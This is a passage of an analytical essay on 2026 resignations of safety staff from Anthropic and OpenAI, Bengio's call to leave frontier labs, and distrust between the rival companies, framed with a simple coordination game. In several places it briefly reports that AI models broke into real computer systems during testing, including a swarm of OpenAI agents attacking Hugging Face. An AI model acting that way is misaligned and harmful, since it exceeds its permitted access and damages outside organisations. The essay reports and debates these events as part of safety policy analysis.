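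Both sides can cite Anthropic's record. In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei answered a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI-policy campaigner, by listing considerable sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. Mowshowitz goes through both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei pointed out that the company had delayed a powerful model called Mythos, backed a Californian safety law, refused to sell to companies based in China, and clashed with the US Defense Department. Calvin's complaints included that Anthropic was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and that it had dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

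The dropped promise is the strongest evidence against the theory of the careful developer, because the promise was the clearest sign that Anthropic would limit what it did to keep up with its rivals. Staff who stay to influence such decisions should also count the ones they lose.

### Resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February. He had led its Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and had worked on defences against people using AI to make biological weapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell letter, in which he said the organisation constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". He wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. Landymore complained in *Doom and Gloom* that the letter contained poetry but almost no specifics. Colleagues and outsiders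 could sympathise with the letter, but it didn't identify any decision they could challenge.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken into real computer systems during testing. In the most serious incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to build such AI first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

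Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He expected it to cut corners as the pressure grew. His accusation was therefore mainly a forecast about incentives, which an outsider could make about as well as an employee of four months. He was better placed than an outsider to report what colleagues told one another. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he had heard them call the next year or two "crunch time".

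He had at first planned to leave without saying anything publicly. When he did speak, he asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning.

Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from existing models low but worried about what might be built next. Sam Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

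These statements complicate the comparison between staying and leaving. A safety lead who says the company has no plan lends it less legitimacy than one who keeps quiet, so candour lowers *L*. It may also lower *p* if managers leave the person out of decisions as a result, but there was no sign of that in Hubinger's case.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement, which prompted him to explain why earlier than planned. He was joining METR to evaluate AI companies' systems from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that many of his former colleagues feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue. He thought the public would never demand restraint without seeing what was happening inside the companies,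 so he wanted the companies to report dangerous incidents and submit to independent checks.

Coxon's posts had more than 125 million views. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) reports. Within days Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but Donald Trump did not. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

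Around the beginning of October, David Robinson left OpenAI. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he said that OpenAI's culture was broken. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he objected that this method allows failures to happen, and that they could do more damage as models become more powerful.

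Robinson's criticism was more specific than Sharma's, and he proposed remedies. He wanted companies to learn from fields with long experience of dangerous technology and develop new science for checking how models behave when nobody is watching before making them much more capable. OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* also quotes Robinson's admission that an announcement like his had become "something of a cliché". If so, each new resignation may attract less attention than the last, making public resignations less effective.

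### Bengio's appeal and the break with Anthropic

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio addressed an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He begins by admitting that for years he wrongly played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't bear to think that his life's work might do harm. He thinks people at the companies could be reasoning the same way.

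Bengio said he wasn't judging those who stayed, and agreed that they had information and resources that outsiders lacked. But he thought their safety work wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with shipping the next model. He rejected both the argument that America must beat China and each company's belief that it alone would use superintelligence morally, since none of them was ready to build it safely. He urged people who put safety first to leave, and offered LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, as an alternative. LawZero is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

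Bengio's offer addresses the value of the next job, which the simple comparison leaves out. The offer also gives him an interest in the outcome, because he wants to hire the people he is advising to resign. His account of motivated reasoning gives employees a good reason to distrust a high estimate of their own influence. It is a weaker reason for all of them to leave, because they may also overestimate what they could achieve at a new non-profit. His advice works best if many people take it at once, so that the companies can't easily replace them.

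Anthropic's stock market listing in November made the quarrel public. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety released the MisAnthropic Statement, which criticised the risks Anthropic was taking. The statement soon had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter. On 19 November more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Coxon spoke to the crowd, which demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors by themselves.

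*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a bitter break between Anthropic and some prominent members of the movement that had supported it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Former employees said that Anthropic had sometimes struggled to preserve its culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

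Nobody has surveyed the field to check Adler's remark. The people he described could also think that Anthropic is the most careful company. If it is also the most capable, it may be the most likely to build superintelligence first, and so the most likely to cause a disaster. Mowshowitz similarly says that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what is needed. Much of the community has not broken with Anthropic, because many community members work there.

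### Whether the departures changed anything

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation helped to produce the calls for a slowdown, but Amodei gives other reasons. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that two things convinced him that Anthropic's existing efforts weren't enough. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, these were that AI had started to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman said that his company had been discussing the subject for weeks. Resignations probably made it easier for the two men to speak publicly and harder to stay silent, but there is little evidence that they changed either man's mind.

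Employees who stayed can also claim some influence. More than 1,300 of them signed the "Pacing The Frontier" letter in July. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to the letter, while they investigated what their models had done. Yet on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. By the autumn, neither the letter nor the resignations had stopped the companies from building more capable systems.

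It is even harder to tell whether resignations leave fewer dissenters inside. Evaporative cooling predicts that they will, and OpenAI looks like an example. Its most safety-minded leaders left to start Anthropic in 2021, two leaders of its team on controlling superintelligence left in 2024, and Robinson and OpenAI's safety chief left in 2026. Coxon's view that people at OpenAI took the danger less seriously than people at Anthropic fits this pattern. But OpenAI also hired thousands of people for other reasons, so any early staff who worried about the danger would have become a smaller share of the company even if none of them had resigned.

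The departures from OpenAI that led to Anthropic's founding in 2021 also weaken any simple argument for leaving. The founders were concerned about safety, but they built a second frontier company that raced against the first. Someone who resigns to evaluate models at METR does not add a competitor to the race.

Coxon's departure from Anthropic immediately led to more public dissent within the company. Hubinger and Marks, while still employed there, made public statements they might not otherwise have made that week. That could change if people like them leave later. If a company published how many of its safety staff leave each year and let an outside body ask them why, researchers could see whether departures come before a change in policy or after safety staff have lost an argument.

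People who stay can also make their decision easier to check by writing down a few events that would make them resign and giving the list to a friend outside the company. Carlsmith said there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and a reader asked him what would show that it had arrived. The same reader quoted Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. That is a sensible question, but without a list of specific events, an employee could easily decide every year that the time hasn't come.

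### Trust between rival companies

Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, published a letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. He was no longer sure the company's existence made the world better, but his main complaint was that Anthropic was too suspicious of its competitors, especially OpenAI. Drawing on a Business Insider report, the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises the letter in *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* ("Former Anthropic researcher: Amodei and Altman could sit down for a proper talk").

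Zarkesh argued that Anthropic keeps advancing AI largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He feared that this gave its staff a lasting incentive to think badly of their rivals. If OpenAI proved trustworthy, Anthropic would lose much of its reason for racing, so its staff may be slow to notice evidence that OpenAI can be trusted. He complained that Amodei had given an important safety disclosure by OpenAI a single sentence. He thought a company can't lead by example after alienating the people it wants to follow it.

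A simple game shows how much this could matter. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both slow down. A company that races gets 4 whatever the other does, and one that slows down while the other races gets nothing. Each should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do the same. If both put the chance at 30%, both will race and get 4 instead of 10. Each will then see the other racing and feel that it was right.

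Distrust can also be accurate. Anthropic's founders had worked with Altman and left OpenAI partly because they didn't trust its leaders. Zarkesh accepted that the suspicion had historical reasons and said that he too had once feared OpenAI's carelessness, though he now thought he had been prejudiced against Altman. Carlsmith makes a related point about companies that say they will charge ahead whatever others do. In the game, the chance that such a company slows down is close to zero, so slowing down in the hope that it will follow achieves nothing. OpenAI doesn't say it will charge ahead regardless, and has publicly supported pacing.

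The companies can cooperate even if their chief executives think badly of each other, as long as each company can check what the other is doing. Amodei's September plan began with independent evaluators, whom Altman also agreed to admit, to confirm that a company was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with other countries, including China. In the game, a reliable report that the other company has slowed down could raise a 30% estimate well above 40%.

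At the start of December, Amodei said that Anthropic would take several voluntary steps to slow the development of its next model. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the laws Amodei proposed alongside these steps, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Legislation would help because, as Benton points out, companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could face claims that they had broken antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude.
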